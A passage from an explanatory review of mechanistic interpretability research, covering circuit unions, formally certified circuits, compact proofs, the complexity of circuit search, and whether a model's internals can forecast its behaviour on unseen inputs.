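Searching on both inputs together, as in simultaneous slicing, would keep both units if both inputs were common. Similarly, the mixed search for addition and entity binding did well on both tasks. But if n = 1 were rare, a search that requires only good performance on average might still remove the inhibitor.

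### Components that suppress others

The same failure could occur in any model where one component suppresses another. For example, a chatbot might have one component that makes it answer in French and a second that switches the first off when the user writes in English. A circuit for English prompts may need neither, since the French component is inactive. A circuit for French prompts needs the French component but not the switch. Their union leaves the switch set to zero, so it might answer English prompts in French.

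Real language models contain components that suppress others. In the Mary and John circuit, one group of heads steers the Name Movers away from the repeated name. Wang and colleagues could find these heads because they matter on the same sentences as the Name Movers. Suppression is easier to miss when the suppressed component matters only on other prompts.

Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) write that researchers studying image models have paid far less attention to inhibition than to excitation, and that standard interpretability tools are not immediately suited to studying it. One reason is that a ReLU unit outputs 0 whether its input is −0.1 or −100, so its output doesn't show how strongly other units inhibit it. Hamblin and colleagues propose studying images that excite and inhibit a feature at the same time, which makes both influences visible.

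If an explanation of a single prompt shows only active features, it leaves out any feature that was completely suppressed, along with the connection that suppressed it. Combining thousands of these explanations would not recover a connection that is missing from all of them.

### Combining circuits in a trained model

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) tried combining circuits in a transformer with about 58 million parameters, which they had trained to edit strings of symbols in ten ways. For example, given the string A B C D, the correct output is A B C D A B C D for "repeat", D C B A for "reverse", D B C A for "swap", B C D A for "shift", and A B C D D for "echo".

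For each task, they searched for a circuit, a small set of neuron activations that reproduced the model's output when they replaced all the others with their averages on that task. They then took unions of pairs of circuits, replacing the activations outside each union with their averages on the first circuit's task. They counted an answer as correct only if the whole output string was right.

In the most striking success, the union of the "repeat" and "reverse" circuits solved 78% of "echo" problems, while "repeat" alone solved 6% and "reverse" alone 0%. The union of "swap" and "reverse" solved 33% of "shift" problems, compared with 7% for "swap" alone and 0% for "reverse" alone.

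On the tasks that the circuits came from, however, combining them always did harm:

| First circuit + second circuit | First task: own circuit → union | Second task: own circuit → union |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat + reverse | 86% → 69% | 96% → 10% |
| Swap + reverse | 94% → 60% | 96% → 45% |
| Swap + repeat | 94% → 84% | 86% → 0% |
| Shift + echo | 95% → 56% | 93% → 46% |
| Reverse + echo | 96% → 80% | 93% → 6% |

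Mondorf and colleagues say that the accuracy of a union of two circuits is generally a blend of their separate accuracies, and that gains on new tasks may come with losses on old ones. Some losses are larger than a blend would produce. On "reverse", the "repeat" circuit alone got 12% and the "reverse" circuit got 96%, but their union got only 10%.

The losses on the second task could have at least two causes, because the union changes both the set of neurons kept and the averages that replace the others. A neuron's average on "repeat" problems may be a poor substitute for its value on "reverse" problems, just as no constant could replace the inhibitor. This may be why the second task lost a larger share of its accuracy in all five unions.

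The averages can't explain the losses on the first task, because that task's own circuit already used the same ones. The only change was that some neurons' activations were computed from the input instead of being fixed at an average. The full model computes every neuron's activation from the input and gets at least 94% on all five tasks in the table. Adding real parts of the model therefore made the circuit behave less like the model, as happened when lines 3, 6 and 7 were added to the slice for n = 1.

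Missing suppressors could have caused this, but the experiment doesn't identify the neurons responsible. The added neurons might also have behaved abnormally because some of their own inputs were still fixed at averages. An unstable search is less likely to be the cause, because five searches for one of the ten circuits found exactly the same neurons from different random seeds.

Mondorf and colleagues take the successes as a sign of some modularity, meaning the model has parts it can reuse in different tasks. The "echo" result shows that the neurons in the two circuits are together enough to solve most "echo" problems under these conditions, but not that the full model solves them by combining repeating with reversing. The full model gets 99.9% on "echo", so adding enough of its neurons to any circuit must eventually produce that ability. A good control would be to add to the "repeat" circuit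 as many randomly chosen neurons as the "reverse" circuit adds. If that raised accuracy on "echo" much less, the neurons from the "reverse" circuit would be contributing something specific.

The successes would also have been hard to predict. Nothing about repeating and reversing strings suggests that the union of their circuits would solve "echo" but fail at "reverse". Mondorf and colleagues found this by running each union on each task. Researchers who combine circuits therefore need to test the combined circuit, including on the inputs that the original circuits already explained.

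## Can a circuit be proved to hold for a whole region of inputs?

A proof can cover a whole set of inputs at once, including those nobody tried, which explanations of single inputs cannot do however many there are. A circuit with such a proof is correct for every input that meets a stated condition, so it is the counterpart of a conditioned slice. Researchers can already prove this for small networks, but as the condition becomes broader, the proofs become harder and the circuits larger.

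### Bounding what a circuit leaves out

The two-unit network from earlier, y = ReLU(x1) + 10 × ReLU(x2 − 5), is simple enough to show the basic method, interval arithmetic. Instead of a single value for x2, we start with a range and work out the range of each later quantity:

| | x2 from 0 to 1 | x2 from 0 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| x2 − 5 | −5 to −4 | −5 to 2 |
| ReLU(x2 − 5) | 0 | 0 to 2 |
| 10 × ReLU(x2 − 5) | 0 | 0 to 20 |

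The last row is the error of the circuit that keeps only the first unit. For x2 from 0 to 1, the error is always 0, so the circuit is exact. For x2 from 0 to 7, the error reaches its maximum of 20 at x2 = 7. Both results are proved, but the second is not much use to anyone who wants to rely on the circuit.

Interval bounds are sound, but they can be far too wide. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for x from 0 to 1. The output is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1 because it treats the two terms as if they varied independently between 0 and 1. In a deep network, each layer starts from the overly wide bounds of the layer before, so the final bounds may be useless.

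### Regions where a network is linear

Splitting the inputs according to which units are active gives tighter bounds. As long as no unit switches between passing on its input and outputting 0, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so its output is a linear function of its input. The two-unit network has four of these activation regions, each with its own formula:

| | x2 ≤ 5 | x2 > 5 |
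|---|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 0 | 0 | 10x2 − 50 |
| x1 > 0 | x1 | x1 + 10x2 − 50 |

If someone studies the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0.5 and finds that the network copies x1, their explanation holds across the whole bottom-left region. It fails once x2 passes 5 and the second unit becomes active. An explanation can also hold across an edge. If the second unit had a weight of 0 instead of 10, the formula would be the same on both sides.

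An activation region is much like an execution path in a program, since the same linear formula gives the network's output for every input that activates the same units. But there can be very many regions. A network with 24 ReLU units has up to 2²⁴ (about 17 million) combinations of active and inactive units, although many may never occur.

A verifier is a tool that tries to prove a property of a network for every input in a given set. Many verifiers first compute bounds for the whole set. If the bounds are too wide, they split the problem into two cases, one where a chosen unit is active and one where it is inactive, and compute tighter bounds for each, splitting again where necessary. In principle, this can settle any such question about a ReLU network, but the number of cases can double with every unit.

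### Checking a circuit against its model

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a verifier to find circuits in networks that process images. They started with a few reference images and defined a region Z, which contains every image whose pixels all differ by at most ε from those of one of the references. A circuit is input-robust on Z if, for every image z in Z,

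|circuit(z) − model(z)| ≤ δ

Here δ is the largest error allowed, and every component outside the circuit has a fixed value, such as zero. In the classification experiments, the two outputs are the logits for the correct class. Unlike an average faithfulness score, this condition does not let errors cancel out or allow any exception inside the region, however rare.

A verifier normally checks one network, but this condition compares two. Hadad and colleagues therefore built a combined network that feeds the same image to the full model and a copy of the circuit. The verifier searches Z for an image that makes the two outputs differ by more than δ. If it proves that no such image exists, the circuit is certified.

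The second condition, patching robustness, runs the circuit on a fixed reference image and replaces the activations of components outside the circuit with those they would have on another image z. For every z in the region, the circuit's output must stay within δ of the model's output on the reference image. To check this, the combined network runs the full model on z and copies the needed activations into the circuit. A version with three branches checks both conditions at once.

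Requiring patching robustness would have exposed the problem with the inhibitor and the booster. With both units set to zero, the empty circuit gave the right output for n = 1. But if the booster can take its value from n = 2, the output is wrong, so the circuit has to include the booster. It then has to include the inhibitor too, because replacing the inhibitor's value with the one from n = 2 would switch the booster on.

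### Four meanings of "minimal"

The search for a certified circuit works like the one by Conmy and colleagues, except that it removes a component only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit still meets the condition. It too can stop at a circuit larger than necessary.

Hadad and colleagues use a toy network with six parts to distinguish four kinds of minimality. Its inputs, x1 and x2, are each 0 or 1. Part a copies x2, parts b and c copy x1, parts d and e both compute x1 XOR x2, and part f always outputs 0. The network combines all six with XOR. Parts b and c cancel out, as do d and e, so the output is always x2.

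| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one part breaks the circuit | a, b, c, d, e, f |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one part breaks it | a, b, c |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | b, d |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | a |

(Hadad and colleagues use a to e as their quasi-minimal example, but removing any one of those five parts breaks the circuit, so it is locally minimal as well.)

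A single pass through the components is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. Faithfulness is not monotonic for ordinary circuits, as the failed unions showed. Hadad and colleagues prove that it becomes monotonic under three conditions: the circuit meets both robustness conditions together, the replacement activations come from a region at least as large as Z, and any mixture of activations from different inputs in that region also counts as a possible replacement. Adding a component then cannot break the circuit, because the proof that the circuit was faithful already covered the component's real activation as one of the possible replacements.

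This also gives a safe way to combine circuits. Suppose researchers certify one circuit for region A and another for region B, and in both cases allow replacements from a region that includes A and B. The union of the two circuits is then faithful on both regions, because it contains a circuit certified for each. However, each circuit may have to be much larger to begin with. In the example with the inhibitor, each already contains both units.

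### Certified circuits in four vision models

Hadad and colleagues tested four networks. One classifies handwritten digits (MNIST), one classifies everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10), and one classifies traffic signs (GTSRB). The fourth, TaxiNet, helps to steer a taxiing aircraft. The components were single neurons in the digit network and, in the others, convolutional filters, which detect a pattern anywhere in an image. They used three reference images for each circuit and compared the certified search with an ordinary one that checked the circuit only on those images.

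| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | TaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change per pixel, ε | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Ordinary circuits robust on the whole region | 19.2% | 46.5% | 27.6% | 9.5% |
| Average size, ordinary circuit | 12.6 | 16.5 | 28.9 | 5.8 |
| Average size, certified circuit | 15.8 | 19.2 | 29.6 | 6.8 |
| Average time, certified search | 10 min | 50 min | 17 min | 3 min |

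The certified circuits were robust in every case, as certification guarantees. The ordinary search took less than a second on average, but most of its circuits failed somewhere in the region, even though the region covers only changes that a person can hardly see. The percentages exclude the 1% to 5% of checks that ran out of time.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to testing, because the ordinary search never tried any altered images. A search that also tried a few hundred altered images, especially ones chosen to cause failures, would probably have done better, though it still couldn't have ruled out a failure. The result does show that agreement on three images implies little about images almost identical to them.

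Replacement values caused similar problems. Of the circuits found with zero or average ablation, 33% to 63% were patching-robust, depending on the network and the method. Certified circuits were about the same size, and in the digit network they were smaller, averaging 17 neurons instead of 19 or 20. The CIFAR-10 figures are less reliable because 31% of the checks ran out of time.

A certified circuit grows with its region and can end up including most of the network, a weakness it shares with static slices. In the digit network, certified circuits had an average of 14.5 neurons at ε = 0.005 and 28.8, most of the network, at ε = 0.05. None of the ordinary circuits were robust on the larger region, and the certified circuits there had an average of 16 neurons that the ordinary ones lacked. Many of these neurons are probably silent components, which have little effect on the reference images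 but a large effect on some nearby image. In TaxiNet, doubling ε from 0.005 to 0.01 produced circuits with an average of 7.9 of the 8 filters.

All these regions also contain only a narrow range of inputs. For example, a proof about images within 0.01 of three particular sevens doesn't cover a seven in someone else's handwriting.

### Stability is a different guarantee

*Certified Circuits* also offers a mathematical guarantee that the search will find the same circuit if someone adds, removes or replaces a few examples in the dataset it uses. The guarantee does not cover the circuit's output.

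The method runs an existing search on 1,000 random subsets of the dataset. In the main vision experiments, each example had a 60% chance of being left out of each subset. The method adds a component to the circuit if more than 95% of the searches include it, and rejects it if more than 95% exclude it. It makes no decision about the other components, but leaves them out of the circuit too.

Changing one example can affect only the subsets that contain it, which are 40% of the total. Support for a component can therefore fall from 95% to 55% at worst, which is still a majority. A second change could bring it down to 31%, so the guarantee in these experiments covers only one change, with 99.9% confidence. It guarantees that the majority decision stays the same, but the component might no longer reach the 95% needed for a new certificate. Larger datasets allowed guarantees for up to 59 changes.

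A stable circuit can still be wrong. Suppose every example for the two-unit network has x2 between 0 and 1. Every search leaves out the second unit, so its exclusion is certified. Now add a single example with x2 = 7. At most 40% of the subsets contain it, so the majority still excludes the second unit, as guaranteed, even though the new example, unlike the others, shows that the circuit needs that unit.

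*Certified Circuits* also reports tests of the circuits on unusual images, such as the difficult photographs in ImageNet-A. The guarantee does not cover these results. The certified circuits for a large image classifier reached 94% accuracy on ImageNet-A, compared with 60% for ordinary circuits and 7% for the full model.

A circuit with 94% accuracy can hardly be a faithful account of a model with 7% accuracy. The test also ran each circuit only on images of its own class, so a "crocodile" circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would have scored 100%. The results suggest that the method removes components that respond to misleading details, such as the wrist in pictures of digital watches. That may help improve a classifier, but it is little help in predicting how the model itself will behave on new images.

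### Reading the weights

A network's weights are the same on every input, so an analysis based on them might not depend on particular runs. The main obstacle in a language model is its blocks of neurons, where many neurons contribute to each meaningful feature and each neuron contributes to many features. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced these blocks with transcoders, which are wider layers trained to give the same outputs while using only a few features at a time.

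Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the model's running total when active. The direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same position in the text is

activation of the earlier feature × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

The activation depends on the input, but the part in brackets is fixed. If the fixed part is 0.5 and the earlier feature has an activation of 3, the feature contributes 1.5. On an input where the feature is inactive, it contributes 0, and an analysis of that run alone would miss the connection, although someone reading the weights would still see the 0.5.

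Dunefsky and colleagues tested this by trying to work out what activates a feature in GPT-2 small without reading any of the text that activated it. In one case, they traced a feature back to earlier features for semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket. They guessed that it responds to semicolons in citations such as "(Smith, 1969; Jones, 1984)". They then read the text and found that their guess was right.

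Weights alone don't show which features are ever active together. A strong connection may never matter because other features always cancel it out, so a list of connections, like a static slice, can include too much. It can also leave things out, because the transcoder only approximates the original block. Dunefsky and colleagues measured the approximation's accuracy on a sample of ordinary web text. If the block does something unusual on inputs missing from the transcoder's training text, the transcoder may not reproduce it. Their method also takes the attention patterns from a particular run, so it does not explain why a head attends to one word rather than another.

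Researchers soon used transcoders on larger models and in other fields, but this work does not provide guarantees. The single-prompt graphs that Ameisen and colleagues made for Claude 3.5 Haiku use a later version of transcoders. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) separates fixed connections from changing activations in the same way, in models of biological cells.

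### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved a result that covers every possible input. They trained 151 very small attention-only transformers, each with a single attention head, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are only 64⁴ possible inputs (about 16.8 million), so they could find the exact accuracy by running them all. They then tried to prove a lower bound on the accuracy with much less computation, using what they knew about how the networks work.

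The attention head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number n as to n − 1, and copies whatever it attends to. Most of the output therefore comes from the largest number.

One proof uses this structure to reduce the number of cases. It replaces an input such as 7, 40, 12, 30 with simpler inputs that have the same largest and last numbers, such as 7, 40, 7, 30 and 12, 40, 12, 30. If the network is correct on all the simpler inputs, it must also be correct on the original. Many originals share the same simpler inputs, so there are far fewer inputs to check.

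Shorter proofs replace parts of the network with approximations and assume the worst about whatever the explanation doesn't cover. Gross and colleagues call this worst-case assumption pessimal ablation. It gives an unexplained component the most damaging value it could take, whereas ordinary ablation gives it a typical value and so misses the error that a silent component could cause. For the two-unit network with x2 from 0 to 7, pessimal ablation would set the second unit to 2, which reveals the full error of 20.

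| Method | Approximate number of operations | Proved accuracy, average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Also approximate parts of the network | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second method needs about four million times less computation than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. The third needs even less computation, but its bound is much weaker. Understanding the network better helped Gross and colleagues raise the bound from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation. They used the fact that some terms hardly vary with one of the input numbers.

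This makes the proved accuracy a stricter test of an explanation than faithfulness. If a researcher has overlooked something important, the worst-case assumption lowers the bound, while a faithfulness score may stay the same. But the bound is on average accuracy over the inputs, so a proof of 99.92% accuracy still allows about 13,000 wrong answers among 16.8 million and does not identify them.

The main obstacle to proofs about larger networks is small errors that no one can explain. In practice, such errors often partly cancel out, but without a reason to expect this, a proof has to cover the case where they all add up. If an error of 0.01 could double at each layer, the worst-case error would exceed 10 after ten layers, even if the actual error never grew. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of four matrices separately, the worst-case error of their product was orders of magnitude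 larger than the actual one, which made the resulting bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small.

Wu, Jaburi, Gross and others have since extended the approach to small networks that learn operations from group theory, a branch of algebra. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), compact proofs and the verified circuits of Hadad and colleagues were still limited to small models as of August 2026.

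### How hard the search is

Better software alone may not remove this limit. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how hard it is to find a circuit below a given size that gives the same output as the network when everything else is set to zero. They studied this for multi-layer perceptrons, which are networks made only of layers of neurons.

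For a single input, the problem is NP-complete. A proposed circuit is easy to check by running it, but there may be no efficient way to find one. For all inputs, even checking is hard, because any input could be a counterexample. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this version is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that most computer scientists believe contains harder problems than NP does. Both versions remain hard even if the network is shallow or the circuit is allowed to be slightly larger than the smallest.

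A quasi-minimal circuit for one input is much easier to find. A search can remove components in a fixed order until the circuit breaks, and the last one removed is a component the circuit needs. A binary search for that breaking point would take only about 15 tests across GPT-2 small's 32,000 connections. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that the search method of Conmy and colleagues succeeds mainly at this easier task. They think this helps to explain why the circuits it finds can look faithful on a dataset and fail elsewhere.

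That is part of the explanation, but a more basic problem, as the two-unit network showed, is that the inputs studied may not provide enough evidence, however much computing power a researcher has. The complexity results apply even to someone who has every weight and therefore all the evidence. They describe the worst case, and trained networks could be easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the experiments so far suggest otherwise. Once a verifier has certified a circuit, the result holds even if a difficult search found it by luck.

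### The distance to language models

The largest network that Hadad and colleagues tested has about 270,000 parameters, judging by the sizes of its layers. GPT-2 small has over 400 times as many, and Llama-3.1-8B, which is small by current standards, has about 30,000 times as many. Verifiers can handle some image classifiers with millions of parameters, but to certify a circuit they must check the model and the circuit together, and repeat the check for every component the search tries to remove.

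Transformers are also hard to verify for reasons other than their size. Attention multiplies activations by one another, so a transformer isn't linear even over inputs that activate the same units. It is also less clear what region of inputs to choose for text than for images. Changing every pixel of an image slightly gives another image, but a word such as "Mary" can't be changed slightly in the same way. Researchers can make small changes to the numbers that represent the word inside the model, but most of the results don't correspond to any word.

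One alternative is to list the texts that the proof should cover. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verified a three-connection circuit that closes quotation marks, for a stated set of 1,280 prompts. The model was about the size of GPT-2, but the researchers first had to remove its normalisation steps and replace some attention heads with short programs, so the proof applies to the modified model. Because 1,280 prompts are few enough to run one by one, the work is more valuable for demonstrating the method than for the number of inputs it covers.

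The other option is to prove something narrower about an unmodified model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes an observation about a pretrained transformer on a single input, for example that a head attends mainly to certain words, and proves that it still holds when the input changes by up to a set amount. These certificates distinguish between published findings that look equally good on a single input. However, they only cover what individual attention heads attend to, and the model's answer can change within a region even if a head attends to the same words throughout.

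## Can a model's internals predict what it does on unseen inputs?

Nobody can yet prove how an unmodified language model will behave over a wide region of inputs, but a prediction that is usually right can be useful without a proof. Researchers have used models' internals to make two kinds of prediction. In a forecast, they use what happened inside the model on familiar inputs to predict its behaviour on a new input before anyone runs the model on it. In a check, they run the model on the new input and use the resulting activations to estimate whether its answer is right.

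Only a forecast applies to inputs that nobody has run the model on. A check gives better evidence about the one input it examines, because the activations will show any component that was inactive on earlier inputs but is active on this one.

### Two rules for brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues tested forecasting in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* by training 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fit the training data:

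- Equal count: the string is true if it has as many opening as closing brackets.
- Nesting: the string is true if it also never has more closing than opening brackets at any point, reading from the left.

Every training string satisfied both the counting rule and the nesting rule, or neither, so a network could classify all of them correctly by either rule. The new strings, such as `())(()`, have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but break the nesting rule. A network that only counts brackets labels them true, while one that checks the nesting labels them false.

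The networks had one to three layers and differed in number of heads, random starting weights, order of training data and strength of weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small. All of them classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. On 1,000 new strings, 66 networks output "true" every time, 28 output "false" at least 90% of the time, and most of the rest were in between. Like the three versions of the two-unit network, they behaved alike on familiar inputs and differently on others. Unlike those versions, they got their weights from training rather than by hand, although Li and colleagues chose training data that left the rule open.

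Eighteen of the one-layer networks answered "true" for new strings that began with an opening bracket and "false" for those that began with a closing one, which followed neither rule. On familiar strings, this shortcut would misclassify half of those whose correct answer is "false", so networks with 99% accuracy can't have relied on it there.

Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is left over from early training. Many one-layer networks seemed to go through a stage of applying it to the new strings, and later training may have suppressed it on familiar strings without removing it. Weight decay tends to shrink weights that a network no longer needs. All 60 one-layer networks trained with weight decay ended up counting brackets, while 18 of the 30 trained without weight decay ended up with the shortcut. The study did not isolate the components responsible, but they would be silent components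 that arose in ordinary training.

### Reading the rule from attention

To forecast which rule a network would follow, Li and colleagues looked at its attention heads at the end of each string, where the network gives its answer. They wanted to know whether a head distinguished the positions that break the nesting rule. In `())(()`, only the third bracket does:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
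|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| Opening minus closing so far | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An attention head tracks violations in a string if it gives every violating position more attention than any non-violating position, or gives every violating position less. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position. Familiar strings with unequal numbers of brackets often contain both kinds, so researchers can find these heads without the new strings.

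A hierarchical head tracks violations, which counting brackets doesn't require, so its presence suggests that the network follows the nesting rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head classified most of the new strings as false, but only 68% of the networks that did so had such a head. No one-layer network had a hierarchical head, and none followed the nesting rule.

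Li and colleagues also fitted forecasts on 150 networks and tested them on the other 120, over 50 random splits. They measured success by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen nesting network scores higher than a randomly chosen network of another kind. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect forecast gives 1. In a harder test, they held out every network with a particular combination of depth and weight decay.

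| Basis of the forecast | Random held-out networks | Unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For someone who had already seen other networks trained the same way, the training details would therefore have predicted a network's rule better than its internals would. For an unfamiliar combination of settings, the training details were almost useless, but the attention patterns were still fairly informative.

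The forecast also requires many networks whose behaviour on new strings is already known. With a single network, a researcher could have guessed that a hierarchical head indicates the nesting rule, but would not have known whether such guesses are right 96% of the time or half the time. The researcher also has to think of the right rules in advance. The search for hierarchical heads would have correctly classed the 18 shortcut networks as not following the nesting rule, but it would not have suggested that they base their answers on the first bracket. Li and colleagues discovered this from the networks' answers to the new strings.

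They repeated the experiment with 79 language models that turn statements into questions. These models have about 19 million parameters each and differ essentially only in their random seeds. English speakers move the auxiliary verb of the main clause to the front, so "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" becomes "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" A model that moves the first auxiliary instead would produce "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Both rules give the same question for every training sentence.

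In 59 of the 79 models, an early head attended strongly to the main clause's auxiliary on familiar sentences. Of these 59, 76% mostly followed the main-clause rule on new sentences, and they made up 85% of all the models that did. About 53 of the 79 models therefore mostly followed the rule, so predicting it for every model would have been right about 67% of the time. Predicting it only for the models with such a head would have been right about 72% of the time, only a small improvement.

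### Heads that oppose the rule they predict

To test whether the hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, Li and colleagues made every head in a bracket network attend equally to all earlier tokens, which removes any tracking of violations.

The effect of the ablation depended on the type of head. Violation-detecting heads always give more attention to the violating positions. Networks that had them on the new strings followed the nesting rule less after the ablation, so these heads probably supported the rule. Sign-matching heads, which are much more common, attend to violations only if the string ends with more closing than opening brackets, and otherwise attend to non-violating positions. Networks that had them on the new strings followed the nesting rule more closely after the ablation, so these heads worked against the rule even though their presence predicted that a network would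 follow it.

This reversal appeared only when Li and colleagues classified the heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they used behaviour on familiar strings instead, ablating either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. One reason may be that some heads changed type. Every new string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a sign-matching head should attend to the positions that don't violate the rule. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently attended to the violations, so that description no longer fit them.

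Ablation on familiar strings also did not reliably predict what the heads do on new ones. It lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average on familiar strings but had substantial effects on new strings, and the two effects correlated at just 0.24 across networks. A researcher who tested only familiar strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly matter. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate for the ablation on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones.

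In the question-forming models, ablating the predictive heads changed average behaviour on new sentences by less than one percentage point, and accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect.

### Forecasting a particular mistake

The bracket experiment forecasts a general rule, whereas Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, used a mechanism to find a specific piece of text that would make a model fail. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens and can't see the page, so it has to track the number of characters in the current line, compare this with the length of earlier lines, and work out whether the next word will fit. In their main example, the limit is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". Adding a space and the word would bring the line to 51 characters,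 so the model should start a new line. It gives the line break a probability of 0.79.

Some of the heads involved in counting normally attend from one line break to the one before. Gurnee and colleagues examined these heads in other kinds of text and found that in git diffs, which record changes to code, they sometimes attend to the string "@@" instead. That string is a delimiter in git diffs, so it might be a sensible place to start counting.

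They then inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the lines. The heads now attended to "@@" as well as to the previous line break, and the insertion disrupted the model's prediction of a new line. Inserting "@@" also misled the model when they asked it directly to compare the lengths of two pieces of text.

Gurnee and colleagues tried 180 pairs of characters to see whether any odd insertion would have this effect. Most lowered the probability of a line break moderately but left it as the top prediction. A few lowered it much more, and most of these looked like code or delimiters. Pairs that diverted more of the counting heads' attention also tended to lower the probability more.

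This is good evidence for their account of the mechanism, because the prediction could easily have failed. But the clue came from watching the heads process code, and an explanation based only on ordinary prose would have given no reason to try "@@". Someone could also have found such failures without any explanation by trying a few hundred pairs of characters, just as someone could have found the sentences with repeated names that made GPT-2 small fail. The researchers learned from the mechanism where to look and why the failure happened, but not how many other failures there are.

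### Does a stable circuit mean a reliable model?

A model that uses the same mechanism on many kinds of input may be more likely to handle another kind. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, tested this idea on addition problems. For each connection in gemma-2-2b, a language model with 2 billion parameters, Sun measured how much worse the model's answers became without it. Sun did this separately for 64 kinds of addition problem, with one to eight digits in each number, and compared how the connections ranked in importance across these kinds.

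The rankings formed several groups. Sums with the longer number first were mostly in a different group from sums with the longer number second, although the order doesn't change the answer. The model's accuracy also depended on the order. It got 70% of sums right when a six-digit number came before a two-digit one, but only 47% when the two-digit number came first.

Sun found something similar in phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on logical expressions such as "not (not True)". Adding brackets can't change the answer when "not" is the only operator, but it changed which of the model's connections mattered and lowered its performance by 40%.

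These results link unstable circuits to poor generalization, but they are not forecasts, because Sun found each circuit on the same kind of problem used to measure accuracy. Finding the circuit for eight-digit sums requires running the model on eight-digit sums, and it is easier to check those answers directly. Instability is also not always a bad sign. In expressions that also contain "and", brackets can change the answer, so a good model should treat the versions with and without brackets differently. Researchers therefore have to know which inputs should share a mechanism before they can interpret a difference between circuits.

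Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, did make a forecast. They used a dataset with four styles of image: photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained 48 image classifiers on three of the styles and tried to predict how the classifiers would rank on the fourth without using any images from it. For each classifier, they extracted a circuit for every class in every training style, measured how similar the circuits were, and calculated

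score = average similarity for the same class − average similarity for different classes

where each comparison is between circuits from two different styles. Suppose the "dog" circuits for photographs and cartoons have a similarity of 0.8, the two "horse" circuits have 0.6, and the two comparisons of a dog with a horse give 0.3 and 0.1. The score is then 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. It falls if the classifier recognises dogs differently in different styles, or if its circuits for dogs and horses become alike.

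Ranking the classifiers by this score gave a correlation of 0.88 with their ranking by accuracy on the unseen style. Ranking them by accuracy on held-out images in the training styles gave 0.73. When Banerjee and colleagues used circuits from only one style, the correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so much of the useful information came from comparing circuits across different kinds of input.

Banerjee and colleagues also prove that the ranking by score becomes more reliable as the number of styles grows. The proof assumes that the styles are random draws from one distribution, so it does not cover images unlike any that distribution produces. It also assumes that more accurate classifiers have higher scores, which the researchers support with experiments but don't prove. The score ranks whole classifiers, and they warn that a high score is not evidence that any individual answer is correct.

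### Checking an answer while the model runs

The best results for individual answers come from running the model on each new prompt and using its activations to estimate whether its answer is right. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*.

They start from a causal variable, an intermediate result that the model needs to answer. In their version of the Mary and John task, the variable is whether the answer is the first or the second name. Using prompts that the model answers correctly, they search for the part of the activations that holds this variable. If they have found it, copying that part of the activations from one prompt to another should change the second prompt's answer in a predictable way.

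Their main method, counterfactual simulation, then has three steps:

1. Run the model on the new prompt and save the part of the activations that holds the variable.
2. Paste this part into the model's activations on a number of verified prompts, meaning familiar ones that it answered correctly, and leave everything else unchanged.
3. Count how often the model then gives the answer that the pasted variable should produce.

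Suppose the answer to the new prompt is the first name. One of the verified prompts is "Lucy and Paul were at the park. Lucy gave a ball to", which the model normally completes with "Paul", the second name. When the new prompt's variable is pasted in, the model should answer "Lucy" instead. If 18 of 20 verified prompts give the expected name, the score is 0.9, and the model's answer to the new prompt is probably right. If unfamiliar wording had prevented the model from working out the position clearly, fewer would give the expected name.

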